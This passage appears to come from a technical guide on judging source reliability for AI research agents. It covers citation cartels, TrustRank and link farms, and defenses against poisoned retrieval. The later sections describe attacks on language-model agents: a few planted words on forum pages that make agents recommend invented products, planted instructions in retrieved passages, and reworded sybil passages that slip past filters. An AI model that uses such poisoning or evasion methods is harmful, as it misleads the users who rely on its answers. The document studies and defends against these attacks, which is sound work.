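Individual researchers can also trade citations, and some buy them. *Citation farming* is the sale of citations to authors who want higher counts. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026) examined a networking site where researchers upload papers and found 240 groups of supposedly different authors whose papers had identical reference lists. Separate authors would hardly ever choose identical lists by chance, so even without a null model, this is a strong sign that the same person or group produced the papers in each group. It doesn't establish who paid, because some authors may be cited only to make the lists look natural.

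Other methods combine several weaker signs. *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs* (2026) scores groups of papers partly on how often pairs within the group cite each other. Most papers cite older work that can't cite them back, so mutual citation is rare. The score also depends on whether the number of citations inside a group exceeds what its members' overall citation counts would predict.

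*Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* (Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis, 2026) compared 9,431 pairs of authors. Both authors in each pair worked in the same broad subject and had similar citation records, but one published mostly in low-influence journals and the other mostly in high-influence ones. A program flagged 277 authors whose citation habits were unusual overall and who were far above the high-influence group's average for behavior such as citing co-authors and exchanging citations. Of the 277, 93.5% published mostly in low-influence journals.

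That percentage does not measure how many of them were cheating. Spanakis and colleagues gave the most weight to the habits that best separated low-influence authors from high-influence ones, so the program was bound to flag mostly low-influence authors. The ten highest-scoring authors had published a median of five works in five years, in places such as the *Korean Journal of Soil Science and Fertilizer* and the *Bulletin of Sumy National Agrarian University*. An author with five papers and two close colleagues could get a high score just by working in a small specialty. Spanakis and colleagues think the largest group, with 23 members, was coordinated, because its citations flowed toward a central figure in bursts. But they accept that telling a cartel from a very specialized research group remains a matter of probability.

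They mention two further problems that affect any citation index. *Paper mills*, businesses that sell fabricated papers, fill the network with artificial citations. "Sneaked references" are citations that someone has added to a paper's metadata but not to its text. An agent that relied on the index alone would count citations that no reader of the paper could find.

### A false authority without a ring

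A cluster can make a weak claim look well established even if nobody plans it. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one medical claim through every relevant English-language paper in PubMed, the medical database. The claim was that muscle fibers in the disease inclusion body myositis produce β-amyloid, a protein that also builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibers. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations supporting their statements about it.

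Greenberg focused mostly on the ten papers that reported data bearing directly on the claim. Four supported it and received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. The other six weakened or contradicted it and received 6%. All four supportive papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibers.

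Most of the citations did not lead directly to data. Greenberg counted the chains in which one paper cites a second, the second cites a third, and so on. He found more than 220,000 supportive chains, and 95% of all chains passed through four review articles by a single research group, none of which contained new data on the claim. Greenberg uses the term *amplification* for this growth in support for a claim through citations to papers that did not test it.

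Some claims also became more certain as they spread. One paper suggested that deposits of β-amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it and stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting some version of this claim, but nine of them led to papers that did not mention timing.

To test how much selective citation mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every paper that cited supportive data also cited the equivalent critical data available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the network's authorities. The simulation shows what gave the belief its standing but not whether the belief is true, and Greenberg did no experiments to find out.

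This could happen without a conspiracy. Greenberg suggests that many authors didn't know about the critical data because no review article mentioned it. Scientists also have little reason to keep writing about something they failed to find, and grants are easier to get for work that builds on an accepted idea. The result resembles an *information cascade*, in which people follow the prevailing view instead of their own evidence because they benefit from doing so.

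CIDRE would be unlikely to detect such a case because it looks for too many citations between journals, and the main fault here was too few citations to six particular papers.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Rings are rare, so even a good detector will mostly flag honest groups. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an agent's index contains 1,000 clusters, of which 2% are manipulative. The detector catches half of the manipulative clusters and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

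| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 10 of the 59 flagged clusters (about 17%) are citation rings. An agent that excluded every flagged cluster would lose 49 legitimate groups of sources to remove those 10, and it would still be reading the 10 rings that went unflagged.

The flag is still good evidence. A manipulative cluster is ten times as likely to get one as an honest cluster (50% against 5%), so the flag multiplies the odds by ten, from 1:49 to 10:49. A second sign that is just as strong and unrelated to the first, such as identical reference lists, would raise the odds to 100:49, a probability of 67%. It therefore makes sense to look for another sign when a cluster is flagged.

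Mohasel Arjomandi's results suggest that flags from real detectors are even less likely to be correct. The modified version of CIDRE flagged about 1,000 of 29,611 journals over nine years, and only 12 of those were on Clarivate's stacking list. Clarivate surely misses some manipulation, so the true share of guilty journals among those flagged is probably higher than 1.2%. In a sample of 196 pairs with more reliable flags, 28% had at least one other warning sign, most often a shared publisher, compared with 6% of similar unflagged pairs. A shared publisher is weak evidence of wrongdoing, so this doesn't show that 28% were guilty.

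False alarms are also more likely in small fields, where a single article can greatly change a journal's figures. In 2018, three journals on the history of economics lost their impact factors because of one literature review, as Davis described in The Scholarly Kitchen (2018). The review appeared in *History of Economic Ideas* and had 212 references, 41 of them to the *Journal of the History of Economic Thought*. Those 41 made up 62% of the 66 citations counted in that journal's impact factor.

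Davis found the review's focus on the previous two years odd but found no conflict of interest. The three journals had different publishers, and the authors didn't edit the journals that benefited. By contrast, a review by the editors of a leading cardiology journal cited that journal 261 times without penalty, because it received more than 14,000 such citations that year. A rule based on proportions will catch a small journal for far fewer citations, such as 41.

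If the detector in the illustration wrongly flagged 15% of honest clusters in small fields instead of 5%, it would raise 147 false alarms for every 10 rings it caught, and only 6% of flagged clusters would be rings.

New fields have a similar problem. Nearly all their literature is recent, so their citations naturally fall within the last two years and meet one of CIDRE's two tests. For this reason, Clarivate does not suppress new journals for citation stacking. A null model fitted to older data may also place a new field's journals in a larger neighboring field and underestimate how often those journals would normally cite one another.

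Researchers who publish in a minority language have fewer colleagues who can read and cite them, and indexes often cover their journals poorly. The ten authors whom Spanakis and colleagues scored highest included people writing in Korean, Russian, Ukrainian and Portuguese. An agent that automatically excluded such authors could miss the only studies of a local crop or disease.

A flag should therefore lead an agent to check the cluster, not to exclude it. Kojaku and colleagues warn against using CIDRE to make automatic decisions. An agent can start with the questions they asked about each group: whether one paper or author supplies most of the citations, whether the journals share editors, and whether there is an ordinary reason for the pattern, such as a bibliography. It should also check whether the papers report their own observations, as many of the snail specialists' papers do.

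### What a research agent can use

An agent can't usefully run CIDRE on the pages it has just retrieved. Thirty pages have 870 possible links, counting each direction separately, and most won't exist. The agent also chose the pages for their shared subject, so it should expect them to be connected. If a ring wrote most of them, the ring's habits would become part of the baseline in a null model fitted to those pages.

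The agent needs a background index of many other sources to look up how much the members of a field usually cite one another. For journals, the open index that Mohasel Arjomandi used has 1.96 billion citations. For websites, an index of links from a large crawl of the web could serve the same purpose and help identify link farms, which are groups of sites that link to one another to rise in search results.

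An index can mislead an agent in several ways:

- **Missing references.** Some publishers do not share their reference lists. Seven journals that Clarivate had suppressed for citing themselves appeared in the open data to have no self-citations at all. An agent should record "no data" in such cases instead of "nothing unusual".
- **Links that aren't citations in the usual sense.** The index includes records of people downloading biodiversity data, and each record cites the publications behind the data. Counting these would have given the taxonomy journal *Zootaxa* an impact factor above 600 in 2020.
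- **Unstable results.** Sorting journals into blocks involves some randomness. When Mohasel Arjomandi repeated it, two runs typically had only 62% of their combined flags in common. An agent should give more weight to flags that appear in every run.

Web pages often cite nothing, so for rings like the Apollo-9 articles an agent would need the methods for finding uncredited copies instead.

Greenberg's method suits an agent better in one respect, because it works on a single claim and needs no null model. Greenberg had to read and classify hundreds of papers by hand, but an agent can routinely read a few dozen pages and record which ones contain their own data, which ones only cite others, and which data the rest ignore. The agent still has to find the neglected papers, and following citations from the popular ones will rarely lead to them.

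A ring that knows the test can also adapt by spreading its citations across more sources. In the earlier example, journal A stood out because it gave journal B 92 more citations than expected. If twenty journals of A's size each cited B 13 times instead of the expected 8, B would gain 100 extra citations, but no single pair would look suspicious, since chance produces 13 or more about 6% of the time. Recruiting twenty journals would be difficult, but someone who can post articles through thousands of accounts could easily spread links this thinly. If such tactics reduced the share of rings detected in the illustration from half to a tenth, the detector would find 2 rings and still wrongly flag 49 honest clusters.

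## Passing trust outward from checked sources

The members of a ring control every link they give, so they can evade a citation null model by spreading those links thinly. They have much less control over the links that outsiders give them. In the early 2000s, researchers fighting web spam used this difference to build a defense. People check a small *seed set* of sites, and a program passes trust from those sites along their links. Ring members can exchange any number of links, but they get no trust until one of them receives a link from a page that already has some.

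### PageRank and link farms

PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages, treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves. At each step, every page divides 85% of its score equally among the pages it links to, and all pages share the remaining 15% of the total equally. The algorithm repeats this step until the scores settle. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) write the result as r = αTr + (1 − α)(1/N), where r is the list of scores, N is the number of pages, α is 0.85, and T records how each page divides its score among its links.

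Link farms exploit the equal share. Every page gets it, including one a spammer has just made, so anyone can raise a page's score by creating new pages that link to it. If eleven new pages each link only to a twelfth, the twelfth has 1 + 0.85 × 11 = 10.35 times the score of a page with no incoming links. Pages that link in a loop score even higher, because they pass the same score around repeatedly.

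### How TrustRank works

TrustRank changes one term of the formula:

t = αTt + (1 − α)d

Here t is the list of trust scores, and d divides the 15% equally among the seeds. With 178 seeds, each gets 1/178 of it. Other pages get none, so they can have trust only if a chain of links leads to them from a seed.

The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones, since their writers have little reason to. Gyöngyi and colleagues call this "approximate isolation" because there are exceptions. Spammers post links on unmoderated message boards, and some build "honey pots", which are useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, with hidden links to spam.

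*Damping* and *splitting* limit the damage from such links. Damping reduces trust at every step. With a damping factor of 0.85, a page three links from a seed gets at most 61% (0.85³) of what the seed passed on. Splitting divides a page's trust among its links, so a page with 500 links gives each very little, on the theory that people who add hundreds of links check them less carefully.

A graph of six pages shows how much protection this gives. S is a seed that a person has checked, and it links to two honest pages, A and B. Both link back to S, but someone has also left a link on B to F1, a spam page. F1 links to F2, F2 to F3, and F3 back to F1.

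| Page | PageRank | TrustRank | TrustRank without B's link to F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (seed) | 0.124 | 0.327 | 0.541 |
| A | 0.078 | 0.139 | 0.230 |
| B | 0.078 | 0.139 | 0.230 |
| F1 | 0.252 | 0.153 | 0 |
| F2 | 0.239 | 0.130 | 0 |
| F3 | 0.229 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Ring total | 0.720 | 0.394 | 0 |

PageRank gives the ring 72% of the total score. Its three pages get 0.075 in equal shares and another 0.033 from B, for an inflow of 0.108. None of them links outside the ring, so 85% of whatever enters is still there one step later, 72% after two steps, and so on. These amounts add up to 6.67 times the inflow, or 0.72.

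TrustRank removes the equal shares, so the ring receives only the 0.059 that comes through B's link. The ring still multiplies this by 6.67, giving it a total score of 0.39. Without the loop, F1 would score 0.059, well below A, but 61% of its score returns to it each time around, raising it to 0.153. F1, a spam page, therefore outranks A, an honest page that the seed links to directly. The ring would score zero without B's link.

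Lowering α weakens the loop. With α = 0.5, the ring's share falls to 8%, and F1 (0.044) drops far below A (0.154). But trust also fades faster as it passes to honest pages. At most 3% of the trust would remain five links from a seed, compared with 44% at the usual setting.

### The AltaVista experiment

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on everything the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003. They grouped several billion pages into 31 million sites and treated each site as one point in the graph.

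To choose seeds, they looked for sites from which trust would spread widely. They ran PageRank with every link reversed, so that a site scored well if it led to many others. (On the six-page graph, this picks S.) Many of the top sites were spam, because spammers had copied a large public web directory, links included. Of the top 25,000 sites, the researchers kept the roughly 7,900 that a major directory listed. Gyöngyi then inspected the first 1,250 by hand and kept 178. Each had to be free of spam and have an identifiable organization in charge, such as a university, company or government body, because such sites seemed less likely to turn into spam later.

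For the evaluation, they sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups with equal total scores, so the top group had only 86 sites and the last had 5 million. Gyöngyi judged 50 random sites from each group. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam.

Spam made up almost a fifth of the sample from the second-highest PageRank group and half of the sample from the ninth and tenth groups. When the researchers ranked the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five groups had virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell seven groups on average, while good sites mostly stayed where they were.

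The results were weaker further down the ranking. If a search engine had accepted every site in the top ten TrustRank groups, 86% of the accepted sites in the sample would have been good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. It would also have rejected 45% of the good sites. A high trust score was therefore informative, but a middling or low one was of little use. No independent expert had time to judge the sites, so one of the inventors judged them all after watching search-engine staff identify spam.

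"Good" in this experiment meant only that a site wasn't trying to deceive search engines. Gyöngyi did not check whether the sites' claims were true, so an agent that treats a TrustRank score as a measure of accuracy is using it in a way this experiment didn't test.

### Four repairs

Later methods address different weaknesses of TrustRank. *Topical TrustRank* (Wu, Goel and Davison, 2006) addresses the seeds' bias toward large communities. Suppose 90 seeds are about sports and ten are about image processing. Under TrustRank, a spam page that has deceptively obtained 1% of the sports trust scores 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, while a legitimate page with 5% of the image-processing trust scores only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Topical TrustRank calculates trust separately for each topic and adds the results with equal weight, so the legitimate page ranks higher, with 0.05 against 0.01.

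Wu and colleagues tested this on about 350,000 Swiss sites, 3,589 of which a search company had labeled as spam. The top ten of 20 ranking groups contained 90 spam sites under PageRank, 58 under TrustRank and 42 under Topical TrustRank. Splitting the seeds at random instead of by topic left about 55 on average, so most of the improvement over TrustRank came from the topics. Finer topics, better seeds and two kinds of weighting reduced the number to 33. The drawback is that spam in small communities rises in the ranking along with the honest pages there.

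Some of TrustRank's inventors proposed *spam mass* in 2006. It compares the two kinds of score to estimate how much of a page's PageRank doesn't come from trusted pages. Suppose we guess that half of the pages in the six-page graph are honest, and rerun PageRank with half the usual starting score, all of it given to S. This accounts for 0.070 of A's ordinary PageRank of 0.078, but only 0.077 of F1's 0.252. About 11% of A's score is unexplained, compared with 70% of F1's. Spam mass therefore separates the two pages that TrustRank put in the wrong order.

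Another approach starts from known bad pages and passes distrust backwards to the pages that link to them. *Identifying Link Farm Spam Pages* (Wu and Davison, 2005) describes one version, BadRank, which reverses the links in PageRank and gives the starting score to bad pages. It can catch a page like B that TrustRank has no way to penalize. A talk at AIRWeb (2006), a workshop on web spam, covered a related method, Anti-Trust Rank.

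Distrust can spread too far, however. If an inspector marks all three ring pages as bad, BadRank gives S the worst score on the six-page graph, 0.242, compared with 0.186 for F1. Distrust passes from F1 to B, which links to it, and from B to S, which links to B. It then circulates among the honest pages as trust did in the ring. If the program clears S because a person has already checked it, B keeps a score of 0.079 and A has none. Wu and Davison raise the same objection, using the example of a university department whose home page links to a student's page. If the student joins a link-exchange scheme, the student's page deserves a penalty, but the department's does not.

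Their own method uses thresholds instead. It first marks any site that gets links back from at least three of the domains it links to. It then marks any page with at least three links to marked pages, and repeats this step until it finds no more. Finally, it deletes the links between marked pages but keeps the pages themselves, which can still rank highly, but only through links from unmarked pages.

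Wu and Davison's method, which deletes suspicious links and ranks pages by the remaining ones, needs no trusted seeds and worked well on the link farms of the time. For the search "wireless phone company", an older ranking method filled its top ten with cheap-phone sites that all linked to one another, while the new method's top ten included Nextel, AT&T and Verizon. Across 20 searches, volunteers rated 73% of the new method's top-ten results as relevant, up from 24% with the older method.

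On the Swiss data, the method caught 730 of the 732 domains on the search company's list of spammers. It also marked 70,401 of the 317,640 domains, or 22%. Wu and Davison checked the 52 marked sites that stayed in the highest ranking group and found that almost all were good. One was the Swiss federal government's site, which exchanges links with the national library and other public bodies. Although wrongly marked, it kept its high rank because many unmarked sites link to it.

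This test would miss the six-page ring, because each page in the ring links to a page that doesn't link back. If the threshold were two instead of three, the test would mark only S, which exchanges links with both A and B.

An agent can borrow the idea of deleting links and keeping pages. When a group of sources looks suspicious, the agent can ignore their citations of one another and see what support is left. The deep-sea snail specialists would still have their specimens and the occasional outside citation, while a ring that only repeats a product description would have no support.

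### Honest sites that no seed reaches

All methods that start from trusted seeds penalize honest sites that few people link to. If a careful new laboratory joined the six-page graph and linked to S, but nobody linked to the laboratory yet, its trust would be zero, while each of the three spam pages would have more than 0.11. Spam mass would also penalize the laboratory, because the laboratory's entire score would count as unexplained.

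Trust passed along links fails to reach a large part of the web. More than 13 million of AltaVista's 31 million sites had no incoming links. In a separate test on 65 million pages, Wu and colleagues started from about 194,000 seed pages and found that trust never reached about 80% of the total. Gyöngyi and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their definitions, which say that for a page below the chosen threshold, "we cannot tell anything". An agent should therefore treat a score of zero as missing information and judge the page on its contents.

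The choice of seeds adds its own biases. Requiring an identifiable organization favors institutions over individuals. Gyöngyi also had to leave 43 sites, most of them East Asian, out of the evaluation because they had no English translation. A reviewer who can't read a site can't choose it as a seed either, so sites in whole languages may start with no trust to pass on.

### Trust scores for AI systems

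*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies PageRank to the documents that an AI system searches for information about cyberattacks. These documents rarely link to one another, so a language model compares each pair on similar subjects and scores, from 0 to 1, how much the later document continues the earlier one. AuthRank treats this as a citation from the later document to the earlier one. It then lowers the scores of old documents and raises the scores of documents by authors whose previous work scored well. The system retrieves twice as many passages as it needs and keeps the half with the highest scores.

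On a standard set of questions with one to five planted documents each, AuthRank improved answer accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. Jia and colleagues also tested five questions about hacking groups, each with ten planted passages. The system answered four correctly. For the fifth, it retrieved only planted passages, all with low scores, and declined to answer. In another example, an attacker's blog post vouched for a web address that the attacker planned to use later. AuthRank changed the model's answer about the address from "benign" to "don't know." These examples come from only about 300 excerpts, and Jia and colleagues call them illustrative.

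AuthRank has no seed set, which makes it vulnerable to the problem it is meant to solve. It infers a citation when one document continues another, as articles written to support one another do. Only later documents can cite earlier ones, so a ring of articles can't pass score around in a loop, but it can still raise the score of its first article. If the model linked eleven later articles only to the first, the first would again have 10.35 times the score of an uncited document. The experiments did not test this because Jia and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the scores. They suggest starting from a small set of verified authors, which would make AuthRank similar to TrustRank.

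They also point out that a truly new report from an unknown author gets a low score, for the same reason a planted one does. In security work, the first report of an attack is often the most valuable. They did not measure how often AuthRank suppresses such reports.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from checked documents. Their program connects documents that share a source, support each other or contradict each other. It then looks for trust scores between 0 and 1 that fit people's ratings while keeping the scores of supporting documents close together and those of contradicting documents far apart. If a person rates one document as reliable, the score of a document that supports it moves toward 1 and the score of a document that contradicts it moves toward 0.

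In tests on three sets of questions, half the questions had planted documents that contradicted the right answer, and the program received ratings for 30% of all documents. Factual documents made up 77–96% of its top five, compared with 38–57% when a search tool ranked documents by relevance alone. In one comparison, spreading the ratings raised the share of factual documents from 62% to 92%.

Part of that gain came from an easy setup. Two of the question sets had no information about sources, so Li and Chen invented source groups and never put factual and planted documents in the same group. A single rating then showed whether its whole group was factual or planted. Without these groups the figure was 79%, which is still a clear improvement.

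The method offers less protection against a ring that nobody has rated. Documents start with higher scores if others support them, and when a group is connected only by mutual support and contains no ratings, nothing in the calculation lowers its average score. An agent using this method would need at least one rating in every cluster that matters to its answer.

Asking a language model which sites are authoritative takes less work than building a graph. *AuthorityBench* (2026) tested this using PageRank as the measure of authority, and found that models' judgments generally matched PageRank less closely when the models also saw the text of the page. Polished writing may have misled them. But PageRank measures how well linked a site is, so the result doesn't show that the models misjudged accuracy.

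### One sentence on a trusted site

Link-based trust assumes that whoever runs a site is responsible for what appears on it, but on forums and wikis, nearly anyone can add text to a page that already has a good reputation. Luo and colleagues treat editing an existing page as a different threat from publishing a new one because the edited page already ranks well in searches.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured the effect with an attack they call WARP. They gave three open research agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and canceling a subscription. User-generated pages made up 17–23% of the pages retrieved, and the same few pages often came up for many related questions. Without posting anything on the real web, the researchers then intercepted the search results and added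 about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to one such page per topic.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the edited page | Reports naming the invention, in those runs | Reports naming the invention, in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The range usually quoted from this experiment, 38–51% of reports, covers only runs in which the agent retrieved the edited page. Across all runs it was 22–37%, which is still a lot for one sentence on one page. The agents saw only short search excerpts, where 13 words stand out. When they instead received whole discussion threads, with a longer addition that made up at most 4% of the retrieved text, 30–53% of the reports that could have named the invention did so.

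The success rate depended on the subject. When the agents retrieved the edited page, they often recommended an invented roadside-assistance company but seldom an invented cryptocurrency. When one agent was tested on 460 further questions about medical supplements, 10% of its reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist. All of these agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model than current ones. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test commercial agents without planting false text on the live web. They found that user-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research, so exposure probably varies widely between agents.

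TrustRank would not help here and could make things worse. Many reputable sites link to large forums, so a large forum would have a high trust score, and the planted sentence would inherit it. Gyöngyi and colleagues faced a similar problem in 2004, when they excluded 22 sites that hosted personal pages because those sites had too many uncontrolled authors to be classed as good or bad.

Screening the text did not work either. Zhang and colleagues tried three detectors for unnatural wording, but the planted sentences were slightly more fluent than the real comments around them. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reports that a different detector caught every planted instruction but hardly any small edits, such as one name swapped for another.

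Blocking eight user-generated platforms stopped the attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes reports worse, but they measured only a small loss, with the average quality score of one agent's reports falling from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that the scoring program mostly rewards good writing and may not detect when first-hand experience is missing. For example, a forum may be the best source on how people managed to cancel a subscription.

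### Trust in a site, a page and a claim

The forum example suggests keeping three kinds of trust apart.

Trust in a site reflects how reliable its pages usually are. An agent can estimate it from links, seeds or past accuracy and use it to decide which search results to open. Trust in a page depends on who wrote it, who else can change it and whether anyone has changed it recently. Trust in a claim depends on where the claim came from and whether its writer was in a position to know. The BBC is a reliable site, but its date for the Casio watch came from a Wikipedia edit and was only as reliable as that edit.

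Mixing up these levels can greatly change the answer. Suppose a health site's own doctors are nine times as likely to recommend a treatment if it works as if it doesn't, while for anonymous commenters on the same site the ratio is only 1.2. Starting from even odds, a doctor's recommendation raises the probability that the treatment works to 90%, and a comment raises it to 55%. An agent that gave the comment the site's reputation would report 90% for both. An agent should therefore base its trust on who wrote the sentence, and use the site's score only when it can't identify the writer.

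A program can also calculate trust for claims directly, but the same confusion can occur. Jia and colleagues report that an earlier system of this kind, ClaimTrust, could give a false claim high authority if it appeared among many true ones. When they linked individual claims themselves, they separated planted material from honest material well but had trouble converting the results into document scores.

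Some citations express disagreement, so an agent should read each one and pass trust along it only where the citing source relies on the specific claim it cites.

### Who should choose the seeds

*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) points out that in TrustRank, people's choice of seeds shapes what trust means. In a search engine, this choice mainly affected the order of results, but when an agent writes one answer, it can determine which side of a disagreement the reader hears about.

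The agent should not choose the checked sources itself. It would probably pick sites that were praised in its training data or that keep appearing in its searches, and these would include sites in a successful citation ring. Companies that sell agents have the technical means to maintain a list, but some also have advertisers, publishing partners and products to protect. An open directory covers more subjects but contains more mistakes. Wu and colleagues took 20,005 seeds from a Swiss directory and found that 95 of them were on a search company's list of spam sites.

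The best people to nominate seed sources know the field and have nothing to gain from the ranking, such as librarians, reviewers of medical evidence and specialists from competing institutions. Each field needs its own list of seeds, in every language in which people do serious work on it. A second group should check the nominations, and the company that runs the agent should publish the list with the reasons for each entry, so that an excluded site can object. The checks also have to continue, because a spammer can buy a listed domain if it expires.

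Even a careful list of seed sources reflects the views of the people who made it. An agent can test how much this matters by leaving out one seed at a time, or by switching to a list from a different group of experts. If the conclusion changes, the agent should tell the reader that the answer depends on which sources the agent trusted at the start.

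## Filtering retrieved passages that agree too closely

An agent without a link index or a list of checked sources can still examine how the passages it retrieves agree with one another. Researchers have built several defenses that do this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question from a handful of retrieved passages. Some rely on the largest group of passages that agree, on the assumption that most search results are honest. Others remove the group that agrees most closely, assuming that independent writers would differ more.

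### Trusting the largest group

When a model reads ten passages together, one planted passage can change how it interprets the other nine. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevent this with a method called RobustRAG:

1. Split the passages into small groups, of one passage or a few.
2. Have the model answer the question from each group separately.
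3. List the keywords in each answer, counting a keyword once per answer however often it appears there.
4. Keep the keywords that appear in enough answers, and have the model write a final answer from those keywords alone.

A planted passage can therefore add at most one to any keyword's count. For multiple-choice questions, a plain vote is enough and can guarantee a correct answer. Suppose an attacker can plant two of ten passages, and the other eight give the right answer six votes and the runner-up two. The attacker can raise the runner-up only to four votes, so the right answer wins whatever the planted passages contain. On one set of questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and could guarantee a correct answer to 38% against a limited number of planted passages.

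Xiang and colleagues point out that no such guarantee is possible unless the useful honest passages outnumber the planted ones. Otherwise, even a person couldn't work out the right answer from the passages alone.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each passage separately, but it looks for contradictions instead of counting keywords. A second model checks every pair of answers, and the program finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked search results, so it would choose passages 1, 2 and 3 over 1, 2 and 5. The model then answers from the full text of the chosen passages, which loses less information than a list of keywords.

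This is practical for short lists, since twenty passages have only about a million possible subsets. For longer lists, the program repeatedly draws a few passages at random, favoring high-ranked ones, and compares the answers from each draw.

If the contradiction checker never made a mistake, ReliabilityRAG would keep exactly the honest passages whenever fewer than half of the retrieved passages were planted. With an imperfect checker, the guarantee holds only when at most a fifth are planted, and the risk of failure shrinks only as the number of passages grows. Both results assume that honest passages never contradict each other, so they fit simple factual questions better than disputed ones.

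In one test, GPT-4o-mini answered questions from ten passages, one of which contained planted instructions to the model. When that passage came first, the model's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 31.2% without a defense, but only from 66.0% to 59.6% with ReliabilityRAG.

### Distrusting the tightest group

Passages written to promote one answer to one question tend to resemble each other. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this resemblance to find them. It converts each passage to an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and sorts the passages into two groups. It then discards a group whose members are too similar, as judged by both their embeddings and their wording.

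The wording check matters because the sorting step always produces two groups, even when no passages are planted. In that case, TrustRAG discarded about half of the passages without the check and 15–29% with it, depending on the set of questions.

TrustRAG's first stage looks for groups of similar passages and can miss a single planted one, so it adds a second stage. The model writes a short answer from memory, compares it with the remaining passages, drops those that conflict and decides which source to rely on. When one passage in five was planted, Llama 3.1 8B gave the planted answer 73% of the time with no defense, 50% after the first stage and 9% after both. But the model could already answer 70% of these questions correctly without any passages, and its memory would help much less with questions about a wristband released last week.

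An attacker can also evade the wording check. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, had a model write six passages per question that supported one false answer in different words. A filter for overlapping words caught none of these groups. A filter based on embeddings caught 85.8% of them but also flagged 1.8% of pairs of honest passages on the same topic. Loosening it to catch 98.6% raised the false alarms to 12.1%.

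Rewording also made the planted passages more persuasive. Lee and Kim gave Qwen2.5-72B six planted passages along with two that supported the right answer and two fillers. The model gave the planted answer 4.0% of the time when the six were near-identical and 22.8% when they were reworded. Even with the reworded passages, it most often declined to answer or gave some third answer, and it was right only 19.2% of the time. An attack can therefore keep a model from answering correctly without getting it to give the planted answer.

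CoordGuard drops the wording check and looks for passages that are close both to one another and to the question. Li, Guo and Xu (2027) describe it in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, a conference paper that they released in October 2026. It works as follows:

1. Use embeddings to measure how similar each passage is to the question and to every other passage.
2. Multiply each pair's similarity by the lower of the two passages' similarities to the question. If two passages have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and of 0.8 and 0.7 to the question, the pair gets 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.
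3. Link the pairs whose result is well above the median for that search.
4. Score each linked group by multiplying its average internal similarity, its average similarity to the question and the logarithm of one plus its size.
5. Remove the group with the highest score.

One version always removes that group. A gated version removes it only if its score is unusually high, for example higher than the scores from 80% of searches known to have returned no planted text. Neither version needs the right answer or examples of planted text.

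### Testing both assumptions together

Li and colleagues compared these defenses on 1,000 questions. For each question, they planted three passages that gave the same false answer in different words. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, read the five highest-ranked passages. Across 4,000 runs, at least one planted passage reached the top five 94.1% of the time, and all three did so 52.9% of the time. A few planted passages among millions of honest ones can therefore make up most of what the model reads.

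| Defense | Gave the planted answer (runs with a planted passage in the top five) | Correct when nothing was planted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG | 51.2% | 21.6% |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 31.3% | 29.9% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 27.0% | 21.7% |
| CoordGuard, gated | 33.1% | 31.5% |
| CoordGuard, always removing | 16.7% | 19.2% |

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG share a row because, with answers of only a few words, both methods effectively chose the most common answer. They gave the planted answer 22.8% of the time when one of the top five passages was planted, and 51.9% of the time when two were. The rate rose because two planted passages that agree can make their answer the most common if the other three passages all give different answers. These results don't contradict the methods' guarantees, which don't cover a planted majority.

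CoordGuard has the opposite weakness. It does worse against one planted passage than against two or three, because a single planted passage usually has no other passage to form a group with. In a separate test that kept the question and the honest passages fixed, the version that always removes a group gave the planted answer 21.3% of the time with one planted passage, 6.7% with two and 8.1% with three.

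The main test made the attack easier by adding the planted passages directly to a shortlist of candidates. When the passages had to be retrieved through the full search, they reached the top five in 76.6% of runs and formed a majority in 19.9%. The two majority-based methods then gave the planted answer 41.7% of the time. CoordGuard gave it 17.8% of the time when it always removed a group and 33.3% with the gate.

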